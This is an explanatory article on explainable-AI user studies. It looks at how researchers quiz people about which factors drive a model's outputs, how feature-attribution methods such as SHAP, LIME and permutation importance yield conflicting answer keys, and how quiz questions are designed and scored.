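# Testing whether people understand an AI system by asking which factors drive its outputs

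## What it means to test someone's understanding of an AI system

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. One way to check whether an explanation has worked is to quiz the person who received it. Suppose a woman applies for a loan online. She enters her income, her debts and the number of payments she has missed, and the bank's system turns her down. Beside the refusal, a bar chart shows how much each of these factors weighed in the decision, with longer bars for those that weighed more. A researcher then asks her which factor counted most.

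A researcher can test a participant's understanding of an AI system by asking which factors drive its outputs and then marking the answer right or wrong. The researcher can instead ask how well the participant feels she understands the system, which has no wrong answer. Both kinds of question are common in studies of AI systems, and papers report the results of both as "understanding".

### Learned weights and explanations

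A factor is a piece of input information, such as income or a test score, that a system can use to produce its output. (Many papers call it a "feature" or an "attribute".) In older software a programmer decided how much each factor counted, for instance with a rule that refused anyone who owed more than half a year's income. Most current systems learn this from data. The bank collects records of old loans, each with a label for whether the borrower repaid. A training program starts from arbitrary weights, computes an output for the old cases, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. In the simplest kind of system, a linear model, the result is a weighted sum:

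score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the applicant's value on one factor, each w is the learned weight of that factor, and b is a constant. The bank lends if the score is above a threshold.

Nobody at the bank chose those weights, but with a linear model the staff can read them. A neural network may contain millions of learned numbers, and because it mixes the factors together at every stage, none of those numbers belongs to income alone. Its makers can see every number and still not know how much income matters. Even readable models can surprise the people who train them. Caruana and colleagues trained one to predict which pneumonia patients would die and found that it had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, probably because doctors give asthma patients prompt and aggressive treatment.

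In this field, an explanation is whatever a researcher or company shows people to make an output understandable, such as a set of similar cases or a statement of what would have changed the result. The most common type in the user studies that *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed is the feature attribution, which gives each factor a number for its contribution to an output. The bar chart on the bank's website is an example. Two common methods for computing these numbers are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the system's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the system's average output and its output for this case, and divides it among the factors.

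For a linear model the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, at least if the factors vary independently of one another. A factor's contribution is its weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value. With invented numbers, the refused application might look like this:

| Factor | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | +0.04 | 50 | 48 | −0.08 |
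| Debt (thousands of dollars) | −0.05 | 10 | 30 | −1.00 |
| Missed payments | −0.60 | 1 | 0 | +0.60 |

If the average applicant scores 0.30 and the bank lends only to those who score above zero, this applicant is refused a loan because she scores −0.18. Debt counted most in her case. But if incomes typically differ from the average by 40,000 dollars and debts by only 8,000, income usually moves the score by 1.6 and debt by 0.4, so income matters most across all applicants. Researchers call a factor's importance in one case local and its importance across all cases global. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make the same distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and their example of a local question is why a particular loan application was rejected. They think people need local knowledge to justify a decision, and global knowledge to look for bias or do science.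 If a quiz asks only "which factor is most important?", the applicant has to guess whether the researcher means local or global importance. Even when that is clear, there are further disputes over what "most important" means.

### What counts as understanding

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well people understood a university admissions algorithm. They adapted their definition of understanding from the computer scientists Weld and Bansal. Under this definition, a person understands an algorithm if they can see which attributes cause its action and can predict how changes in the situation would lead to different outputs.

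The loan applicant satisfies the first half of the definition if she can say that her debt caused the rejection. The second half is harder, because she must also be able to predict whether the bank would have lent to her if she had owed 20,000 dollars instead of 30,000. It would have, since her score would have risen to 0.32. To predict this, she needs some idea of how much weight debt carries and how far her score fell below the threshold, and she can correctly name the most important factor without knowing either. Inferring the first ability from the second is safer. Someone who could predict the output for every possible applicant could work out the effect of any change by comparing two predictions, and could in principle rank the factors too, though she might struggle to explain what she was doing.

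That last possibility is one reason to separate knowing from doing. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing *that* something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing *how* to do or decide something. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) For an AI system, comprehension means knowing how the system works, and enabledness means being able to act on that knowledge. Each ranges from shallow to deep. Native speakers of English use "she is reading" and "she reads" in the right places but often cannot explain the choice, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. The opposite case is a person who knows a lot about spinning wheels and fibres but cannot spin a stable thread.

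Buschmeier and colleagues give their own example of a refused loan. A client asks the bank's system about income, loan amount and repayment term. Her comprehension grows as she learns that these inputs are not independent, and that small changes to several of them may achieve more than one big change. By trying different inputs, she also gets better at predicting the decision and at finding which of her circumstances she could change to qualify, which is enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to grow together, and consider extreme mismatches rare. They also point out that an observer can see comprehension only through what the person does.

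A factor question tests comprehension, but sometimes only a shallow form of it. Buschmeier and colleagues hold that asking people to recall facts cannot assess their understanding, which appears when they have to use what they know in an unfamiliar situation. If an explanation is a chart with one bar far longer than the rest, people can identify the most important factor by doing little more than reading the chart. This is probably the most serious doubt about factor questions, but how much it matters depends on the quiz. People who have seen explanations of only a few cases must make an inference to answer a question about the system in general.

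Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, draw a related distinction between understanding an explanation and understanding the model behind it. They warn against treating evidence of the first as evidence of the second. In their example, a study by Morais and colleagues, most of the experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the major and minor factors, but the reviewers judged that the experts had not understood the model.

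### Four ways of asking

Cheng and colleagues used all four instruments that matter here, so their admissions quiz can provide an example of each. The GRE is an entrance exam for American graduate schools.

| Instrument | What the person has to do | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Factor question | Say which factors affect the output, how strongly, or in which direction | With the rest of this profile unchanged, what does raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 do to the decision? |
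| Prediction question | Say what the system will output for a given case | "How would the algorithm categorize this applicant?" |
| Counterfactual question | Say which change to a case would change the output | Which helps an applicant more: raising the GRE Verbal score from 150 to 165, or raising the GRE Quant score by the same amount? |
| Self-rating | Rate one's own understanding | "I understand the admission algorithm", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |

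The attribute in the factor question is unnamed because most people would guess that higher grades, for example, help an applicant, even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm.

Factor, prediction and counterfactual questions all need an answer key, which here means both the answers that researchers count as correct and the procedure they used to obtain them. For a prediction question, researchers simply run the system on the case and record its output. A person's quiz score is the share of questions she answers correctly, and papers usually call it objective understanding. The self-rating has no answer key, and papers call it subjective, perceived or self-reported understanding.

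The format of a question does not determine which kind it is. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) studied explanations that show people which changes would leave an AI's output the same. Participants used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed that parchment colour, word count and year of creation were each relevant to the AI's decision. These were factor questions, despite looking like self-ratings, because participants were rating the AI and could be wrong about it. The paper describes these ratings as a direct measure of what people had learned, and a separate prediction task as an implicit one.

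The names for these questions also vary. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the prediction question "forward simulation". In what they call "counterfactual simulation", a person sees a case, its output and an explanation, and says what would have to change to produce a different output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which evaluates explanations of language models, uses the same term for a prediction question about what a model will do with an altered input. A person could do well at that without being able to find the change that would get a loan approved.

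Researchers ask about factors because prediction, though close to what people mean by understanding, can be too hard a test. Rong and colleagues, citing Lipton, say that asking people to simulate a model makes sense only if the model is simple enough for a person to hold in mind. For larger models, they suggest the easier task of asking which features the model actually uses. An applicant cannot compute a neural network's output in her head, but she may well have learned that it ignores her postcode. A low score on prediction questions could therefore mean that she learned nothing, or that the task was too hard for anyone. Factor questions can detect such partial knowledge, but they are easier to answer from a superficial reading of an explanation.

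### Where the practice came from

Psychologists call a person's idea of how something works a mental model. By the early 1980s, well before explainable AI had a name, they were writing about the mental models people form of machines and physical systems. Human-computer interaction researchers then used the concept to find out what users believed about their software. Buschmeier and colleagues cite a 1991 work by Sasse for methods that include asking users to explain a system and asking them to predict its performance, which is effectively a prediction question.

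Kulesza and colleagues divided users' mental models into functional ones, which are enough to operate a system, and structural ones, which include how it works inside. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) match the functional model to enabledness and the structural model to comprehension. Their own experiment involved 200 lay users and a system that predicted people's incomes. They used prediction questions to measure functional understanding because, they argue, it is generally easier to measure than deep structural knowledge. That is a fair reason to choose a measure, but it means that a study's method sometimes determines its definition of understanding.

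Machine-learning researchers were late to start testing people's understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that claims of interpretability mostly relied on a feeling that "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable and then looked for the best model in the class. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a less demanding level, which includes quizzes about a system, lay people do a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of factors a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim said that the simplified tasks should keep the essence of the real one. It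 is an empirical question whether naming the top factor keeps the essence of a task such as deciding when to overrule a system.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguished explanation satisfaction from a user's mental model. They defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system, and wrote a short rating scale for it that begins with "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." They proposed separate methods for measuring the mental model, which they equated with the user's understanding of the system. The subtitle of the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), also lists the two separately. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance,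 and they offered their measures as a way to test this. If the link between satisfaction and mental models were strong, a satisfaction rating could replace a quiz.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes three levels of evaluation in a similar order: satisfaction, comprehension, and the performance of a human and an AI as a team. The paper evaluates its own explanations only on the first two, because they are not meant to improve team performance.

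### How often researchers set a quiz

Rong and colleagues collected 97 papers with user studies of explanations, drawn from five years of leading conferences on human-computer interaction and machine learning. They list 25 papers that tested people's understanding of a model and 22 that asked people to rate their own understanding, including nine that did both. The other 59 did neither and looked at such things as trust, ease of use, or whether people could follow the explanation itself. The 25 papers with tests used all kinds of quiz questions, so fewer than 25 asked which factors drive a model's outputs. Rong and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations in explainable AI involve people at all.

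Only nine papers use both measures, but they are important because a study can show whether quiz scores and ratings agree only if it gives the same people both a quiz and a rating scale. Rong and colleagues report that quiz scores and ratings often disagree.

Studies in medicine rely far more on ratings than on tests. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and included 82 user studies of explanations in healthcare, nearly all from 2019 or later. Of the 33 that evaluated understanding, 17 relied on self-report alone, and only two tested it by using a questionnaire to draw out people's mental models. The reviewers found this surprising because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. The two reviews use different categories, so their counts are not exactly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The choice of participants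 may be part of the reason. Most of the healthcare studies recruited people with medical training, about 35 per study on average, and researchers may hesitate to take up a busy doctor's time with a test or to test a senior colleague.

Fifty-eight of the 82 studies already had suitable material for a test, because they showed participants which factors had mattered to the AI's output. They did this most often for a single patient, and SHAP was the most common method. Asking the doctors one more question, about which factor had counted most, would at least have established whether they had read the chart correctly.

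## What counts as the right answer

To mark that question, a researcher has to know which factor really did count most, and a single system can have several defensible answers. This is true even of a model short enough to write on one line. Suppose a lender scores its applicants like this:

score = 2 × income − 1 × open debts − 6 × past default

Income is in units of 10,000 dollars, open debts are a count, and past default is 1 for people who have defaulted on a loan and 0 for everyone else. The standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average, is 1 for income and 4 for debts. Five percent of applicants have a past default, so the standard deviation of that factor is about 0.22. The numbers are invented, and for now the three factors vary independently.

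### One model, three answers

A person who has seen the formula might reasonably name past default because it has the largest weight, but the weights depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the weight of income would be 20 instead of 2, and every applicant would still get the same score.

Multiplying each weight by the factor's standard deviation removes the units and gives the factor's typical effect. Open debts now rank first at 4, followed by income at 2 and past default at about 1.3. A default lowers an applicant's score by six points, but so few applicants have one that it seldom explains why two applicants' scores differ.

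The answer can change again for a single applicant. If a man earns 30,000 dollars more than average, has an average number of debts and has never defaulted, multiplying each factor's weight by his distance from the average gives +6 for income and 0 for debts. Having no defaults adds 0.3, because the average applicant has 0.05 defaults.

| Meaning of "matters most" | Income | Open debts | Past default | Answer |
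|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 2 | 1 | 6 | Past default |
| Largest typical effect | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | Open debts |
| Largest contribution to this man's score | +6 | 0 | +0.3 | Income |

The lender also has to turn the score into a decision. Suppose it approves everyone who scores at or above the average. This applicant scored 6.3 points above it. With an average income, he would still have scored 0.3 points above it and got the loan, so the largest contributor to his score did not decide the outcome. Seven more debts would have put him 0.7 points below the average, and the lender would have rejected him, although debts contributed nothing to his score. But which factors could have changed the decision depends on which changes one considers, because the lender would also have rejected him if his income had been just over 31,500 dollars lower.

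Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that this gap between scores and decisions makes feature attributions a poor explanation of decisions. They prefer to look for a set of factors where resetting all of them to a chosen value, such as the average, changes the decision, but resetting only some of them does not. They tried both approaches on 71,938 loans from the platform Lending Club, with a simulated lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23%. For each of four refused applicants, SHAP gave the loan amount the largest value.

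The explanations depended heavily on the choice of reset value. One of the four applicants had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than a regression predicted from the other details of the application. The regression was fitted to applicants whom the system would approve. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues reset the factors to these predicted values instead of the averages, the loan amount dropped out of the explanations and low income became the main reason for refusal. A researcher who asks in a quiz why the lender refused this person needs to state whom they are comparing the person with.

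### Shapley values

SHAP rests on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the factors as the players and the system's output as the winnings. The contribution of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

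Here n is the number of factors, the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the factors in S are known. The same result comes from revealing the factors one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when factor i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, an absent factor must get zero, and a factor's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the factor has a larger effect. In a linear model with independent factors, the order makes no difference. Revealing the successful applicant's income raises his expected score by 6 whether it comes before his debts or after them. The average is therefore 6 as well, and the formula reduces to the one in the table:

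φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The order matters when factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three yes/no factors and the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃. The decision is yes if the score is at least 1. In a case where all three factors are 1, compared with a case where all three are 0, A₃ adds nothing to the score if it comes first, 10 if it comes second and 20 if it comes last. Its average is 10, while A₁ and A₂ average 6 each. Yet A₃ can never change the decision, because it adds nothing when A₁ and A₂ are both 0, and the score is already at least 1 when either of them is 1.

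Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score corrects this mistake but not others. In another of their examples, A₃ adds 1 in two of the six orders, subtracts 1 in two, and does nothing in the other two, so its Shapley value is zero, even though changing A₃ alone would reverse the decision. A participant who correctly said that A₃ mattered would be marked wrong if answers were scored against SHAP.

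Correlated factors cause a different difficulty, because the formula does not specify what values to expect for the factors still hidden. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of filling them in. The interventional version draws their values from the whole population, ignoring any correlation with the factors already revealed. The observational version uses the revealed factors to predict the hidden ones. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) calculates the observational values for the sum x₁ + x₂, where each factor has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The first factor's credit is (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂, which depends partly on the value of the second factor.

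This can look odd in the lender's model. Suppose that each extra 10,000 dollars of income goes with two fewer debts. The interventional values stay at +6 for income and 0 for debts. In the observational version, anyone who knew only the applicant's income would expect him to have six fewer debts than average and a score 12 points above average. Learning that he has an average number of debts then lowers the expected score by 6 points. If we learn his debts first, the expected score doesn't change, and learning his income then adds 6. Averaging the two orders gives +9 for income and −3 for debts. He loses three points for having an average number of debts because people with his income usually have fewer.

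The observational version can give credit to a factor that the system never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but it received observational credit because it correlates with factors in the model. They conclude that interventional values are true to the model and observational values are true to the data, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. When they set each Lending Club applicant's highest-ranked factors to the average, the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional rankings. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, they found more of the 40 with the observational rankings.

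A factor quiz usually tests what people understand about the system, which is a reason to use an interventional answer key. With an observational key, a participant who knows that the model ignores body mass index could lose a mark for saying so.

### Permutation importance

Shapley values explain one case at a time. A common measure of global importance is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. A researcher measures the system's error on a set of cases, then shuffles one column of the data, such as income, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the importance of income.

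*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the exact result for a linear model fitted by least squares, the usual method. On average, shuffling a factor adds 2 × weight² × (standard deviation)² to the squared error per case. For the lender's model, this comes to 32 for debts, 8 for income and about 3.4 for past default. The factors rank in the same order as they do by typical effect, but the gaps are wider because the formula squares the weight and the standard deviation.

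Interactions between factors make the totals harder to interpret. If a lender approves only people who have both a job and a guarantor, shuffling either column disrupts the combination. Permutation importance attributes the full effect of that disruption to each factor, whereas Shapley values divide it between them.

Correlation does more harm, because shuffling creates impossible cases. As Hooker and Mentch point out, a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status would have to make predictions for pregnant men. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them is largely an accident of the training method. Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula with ten factors, two of them strongly correlated, and trained several kinds of model on it. Linear models ranked the factors in the right order, but random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural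 networks gave the correlated pair more importance than three other factors with the same true weight. Random forests and neural networks also often ranked the pair above a factor whose weight was 20% larger.

The forest's ranking would be a strange answer key for a quiz because it reflects responses to impossible cases, such as a pregnant man applying for a loan. One could still defend the ranking as true of the forest, which does respond that way to those cases.

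One of the two main remedies is to shuffle a factor only among values that are plausible given the other factors. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose several ways to do this and report that these methods identify the truly important factors much better than unrestricted shuffling. They add that SHAP is open to the same errors. The other remedy is to retrain the model without the factor, or with a shuffled version of it, and see how much accuracy it loses. Hooker and Mentch found that both remedies reduce the importance of correlated factors, since each factor can substitute for the other. In data on bicycle hire, temperature looked important when they shuffled it and quite unimportant when they also retrained the model. Retraining shows which factors a new model could do without, but the model in the quiz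 may still rely on them.

Researchers can also rank factors globally by averaging the size of each factor's Shapley values over many cases, but the average can hide a factor that has a large effect on a few people. In the lender's model, past default averages only 0.57, the lowest of the three, although it takes 5.7 points from everyone who has defaulted. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in real data. It summarises one set of SHAP values, from a model that predicts whether people earn over 50,000 dollars a year, in four ways. Capital losses ranked eighth by average size but second by range, because a few people had extreme values. Capital gains ranked third by average size but were among the top three factors for only 20% of people, while hours worked had a lower average but were in the top three for 34%.

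### How far the methods disagree

These differences matter in practice because the methods often give different factors. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, and 21 of them had often run into disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all the data scientists thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top factors, their order, and the direction of each one's effect. Factor questions cover the same things.

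Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to the same predictions and compared the results. They measured the share of top factors that two explanations had in common, and a stricter measure counted a factor only if it had the same rank in both. For a neural network that used seven factors to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so one method tended to reverse the other's order. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, with words as factors, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the researchers asked people who work with such methods how they choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite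 method, or said they had no way to decide.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices such as the reference case, and consider the question of which method is correct usually "ill-posed". Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A factor is necessary for an output if changing it alone would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the output however the other factors change. The successful applicant's income fails both tests if one resets it only to the average. In three datasets on income and credit, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues found that the top factors from LIME and SHAP were often neither necessary nor sufficient.

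They also examined a model that used over 200 factors to predict hospital admissions. SHAP ranked demographic factors highest and LIME ranked the patients' complaints highest, while a method based on counterfactuals put triage information first. The differences can be smaller. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) ranks factors by how often they change in the altered cases that flip a prediction. For a model of traffic accidents, its ranking was much the same as SHAP's, but it put the driver's experience first and SHAP put the type of junction first, so the right answer to a quiz that asked only for the top factor would depend on the method used.

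Settling on one method does not solve the problem, because the same method can give different attributions when its settings change, for instance the baseline with which it compares the input (*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, 2026). A researcher also cannot safely take the answer key from a simpler model that makes the same predictions, because models that agree on predictions can still differ in their attributions (*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, 2026).

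Some explanation methods are also inaccurate on models that ought to suit them. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested methods on models that add up separate terms, so the true contributions can be read from the model itself. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when an explanation has the contributions in the right proportions and 1 when it is unrelated to the truth. For an additive model of credit data from the scoring company FICO, SHAP had an error of 0.003 and LIME 0.949. For an additive neural network on the same data, LIME's error was lower, at 0.193. Across 2,000 synthetic models, all the methods became less accurate as the number of factors and interactions grew.

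SHAP's near-perfect results deserve some skepticism. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* shows that, by design, interventional Shapley values recover the terms of a model without interactions, so such a model is an easy test for them. On synthetic data with known importance, *Ψ-Resilience* (2026) found that SHAP's rankings had correlations of only 0.77 to 0.82 with the truth, while those from permutation importance had correlations of 0.69 to 0.81. Some of the shortfall may come from the classifier, which had to learn the pattern from data before either method could explain it.

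### Ways to secure an answer key

The easiest answer key to obtain is the explanation the participants saw. A researcher shows them a SHAP chart, asks which factor matters most, and gives a mark to anyone who names the longest bar. This tests whether people can read the chart, which may be wrong about the system. Someone who read LIME's explanations of the additive FICO model perfectly would get full marks, even though those explanations are almost unrelated to how the model works.

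The problem is worse when a study compares explanations. Suppose one group sees LIME charts and another sees SHAP charts. If the researcher marks each group against its own charts, both can score 100% while naming different factors. If the researcher marks everyone against SHAP, the LIME group loses marks wherever the two methods disagree, even if it reads its charts correctly. A fair comparison needs an answer key that doesn't come from either method.

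A transparent model provides a right answer without relying on an attribution method. With the lender's formula, anyone can calculate typical effects and contributions by hand. But "Which factor matters most?" still has three answers, so the researcher has to choose one definition and put it into the question, as in "Which factor contributed most to this applicant's score, compared with the average applicant?" Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier tests of LIME and SHAP for treating a linear model's weights as the true contributions. People may also find transparent models easier to learn about than a neural network, so their quiz scores may not carry over to one.

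Another approach is to invent the rule, generate data from it and train a system on the data. This allows more complicated systems, but the system may not learn the rule exactly. In one of Hooker and Mentch's simulations, only one of two correlated factors affected the outcome, but the random forest still responded to both in regions where it had no data. Researchers can avoid this by also building the model by hand, as *XAI-Units* (2025) does to test attribution methods.

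Knowing the rule does not settle how to divide credit among correlated factors. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) uses 50 factors in ten correlated groups and defines the correct answer as equal shares within each group. It concedes that a different attribution is legitimate for a model that uses one factor and ignores its near-copy. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) handles this more carefully by calculating a separate correct answer for each of four definitions of importance and reporting results for each. A quiz could do the same, with a differently worded question for each definition.

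Direct intervention avoids the need to define importance. The researcher changes an input, runs the system again and records the result. This works on any system that accepts new inputs, including a language model, where the change may be an edit to the prompt. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that being able to change the input makes causes much easier to establish in a computer system than in nature. In the quiz by Cheng and colleagues, researchers can produce an answer key this way for the admissions question, which asks about raising an unnamed attribute from 40 to 70. The answer holds only for the case and the change in the question. For example, the lender's applicant would have been denied his loan with seven more debts, but not with six. The researcher also has to keep the altered case plausible, for the same reason that shuffling is risky.

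Finally, a researcher can ask only questions on which all reasonable definitions agree. For the lender's model, this rules out asking for the most important factor but allows asking whether another debt raises or lowers the score. It also allows questions about irrelevant factors, with some care. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, a factor that has no effect and is independent of the others gets zero under every definition. The answer is less clear for a factor that has no effect but correlates with a useful one. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several senses in which a factor can fail to matter, and includes such proxies among its test cases.

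Three of the seven machine-learning developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed did something similar without being asked. They looked for factors that ranked high on all four summaries, and one of them became more confident that age was important to the income model. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between definitions calculated from a known model, because several methods can share the same error. The questions that remain after requiring agreement may also be too easy. Anyone who knows that older people tend to earn more could have named age without seeing the model.

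## How the questions are written and scored

To decide what to ask, Yeh, Cowit and Howley, in *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms*, started by finding out what experts know. They wanted to teach people about Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an algorithm that teaching software uses to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. The algorithm uses the student's answers and four probabilities: that she already knew the skill, that she learns it along the way, that she guesses correctly without knowing it, and that she slips despite knowing it.

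Yeh and colleagues asked seven undergraduates who had studied the algorithm to think aloud while working through ten problems. In one, a fictional student called Amari speaks well in debates but gets flustered in vocabulary tests, and the undergraduates had to suggest starting values for the probabilities. The researchers broke the undergraduates' reasoning into steps and kept the common ones, which gave them 19 "knowledge components" in four areas: choosing starting values, working out how the values change, judging whether a student has mastered the skill, and recognising the algorithm's limitations. They then wrote quiz questions that target these components.

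For the three-factor lender described earlier, a similar list might include which factors the model uses, the direction and typical size of each one's effect, and the score an applicant needs. A quiz that asks only for the most important factor would cover very little of this list. The list's quality depends on the experts, and it doesn't determine how hard the questions should be. When Yeh and colleagues later used their test in an experiment, students who had seen no material on the algorithm's limitations still averaged 88% in that area, which left little room for extra material to raise scores. Those who had seen the most averaged 94%.

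### Formats

In the simplest factor question, people pick the most important factor. Their answers show whether they have grasped the main point of an explanation, but someone who picks correctly may know nothing about the other factors, or may be wrong about which way the top factor pushes the output.

Researchers can also test whether people know which factor matters least. Mindlin and colleagues added a random variable called "Work Life Balance" to the descriptions of people whose income their system predicted. It had no effect on the predictions, and the explanations always listed it as the least important attribute. The researchers checked whether participants mentioned it when justifying their final answers, rather than asking about it directly. This catches a mistake that a question about the top factor would miss, since someone can know what matters most and still believe an irrelevant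 factor matters somewhat.

A question about the top two factors requires a little more of participants. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit from six factors, and asked "Which two factors had the biggest impact" on an applicant's score. The paper calls this question "feature ranking", although participants didn't have to put the two factors in order. *CoAX* (2026) has a similar item: "Select the two most important attributes for the AI for this case." This is a screening question to check that participants can read the explanation before they start estimating the system's outputs.

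Ranking every factor gives the most detail, but it is harder to mark fairly. If people must get the whole order right, someone who swaps the two least important factors gets the same zero as someone who reverses the list. A rank correlation gives partial credit. Spearman's version is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of factors and d is the difference between a factor's position in the participant's ranking and its position in the key. With six factors, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, whether they are the top two or the bottom two. Most researchers would consider the first mistake more serious, so they might want to give the top positions extra weight. The bottom of the key may also be unreliable if several factors have almost no effect.

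Direction questions avoid the problem of comparing factors. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi asked whether the applicant's current value on a factor had contributed positively or negatively to the score, and whether a higher value would raise or lower it. These two questions can have opposite answers. In the lender's model, a woman with two fewer debts than average gains two points from her debts, but another debt would lower her score by one point. A participant who reads the chart correctly may still get one question wrong by confusing it with the other. Direction questions also don't test whether participants know how large a factor's effect is, and they have no general answer when a factor raises the output over part of its range and lowers it over another.

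In a true/false question, the researcher supplies a claim and the participant judges it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed people a chart of factors for a disease-risk model and asked them to judge the statement that the model "uses all 7 biomarkers while making predictions, and Glucose is the most important factor". This statement contains two claims, so a participant who rejected it might have been wrong about glucose or about the number of biomarkers. The researchers randomly assigned people to a true or a false version of each statement, which reduces bias from a general tendency to agree. People could also reply that they couldn't infer the answer. With each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, which helps to separate people who know the answer from people who guess correctly.

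Finally, a researcher can ask people to describe the rule in their own words. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a series of curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A small peak or valley in each curve determined its class, and a heatmap highlighted the parts the AI supposedly used. Participants then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders marked a description as correct if it named the peaks or valleys, and as incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend. A third category was for participants who saw no pattern or described only the heatmap, for instance by saying that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

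The coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Open answers can reveal misconceptions that a researcher would not have thought to list as options. But they take longer to mark, and people who have learned a pattern but struggle to put it into words can score too low. The marking also depends on what the researcher wants to test. Some of the heatmaps were deliberately inaccurate, so a participant could accurately describe what a heatmap highlighted and still be wrong about the AI.

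### Answers people already believe

People can answer many factor questions with common sense, such as whether a higher grade average helps an applicant, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes. Their admissions algorithm used fifteen attributes, including three they added to test people. Participants had to say whether raising an "unnamed attribute" would increase an applicant's chance of acceptance, decrease it or leave it unchanged. Nobody has prior beliefs about Unnamed Attribute 1, so people who answer correctly have either learned something about the algorithm or guessed correctly.

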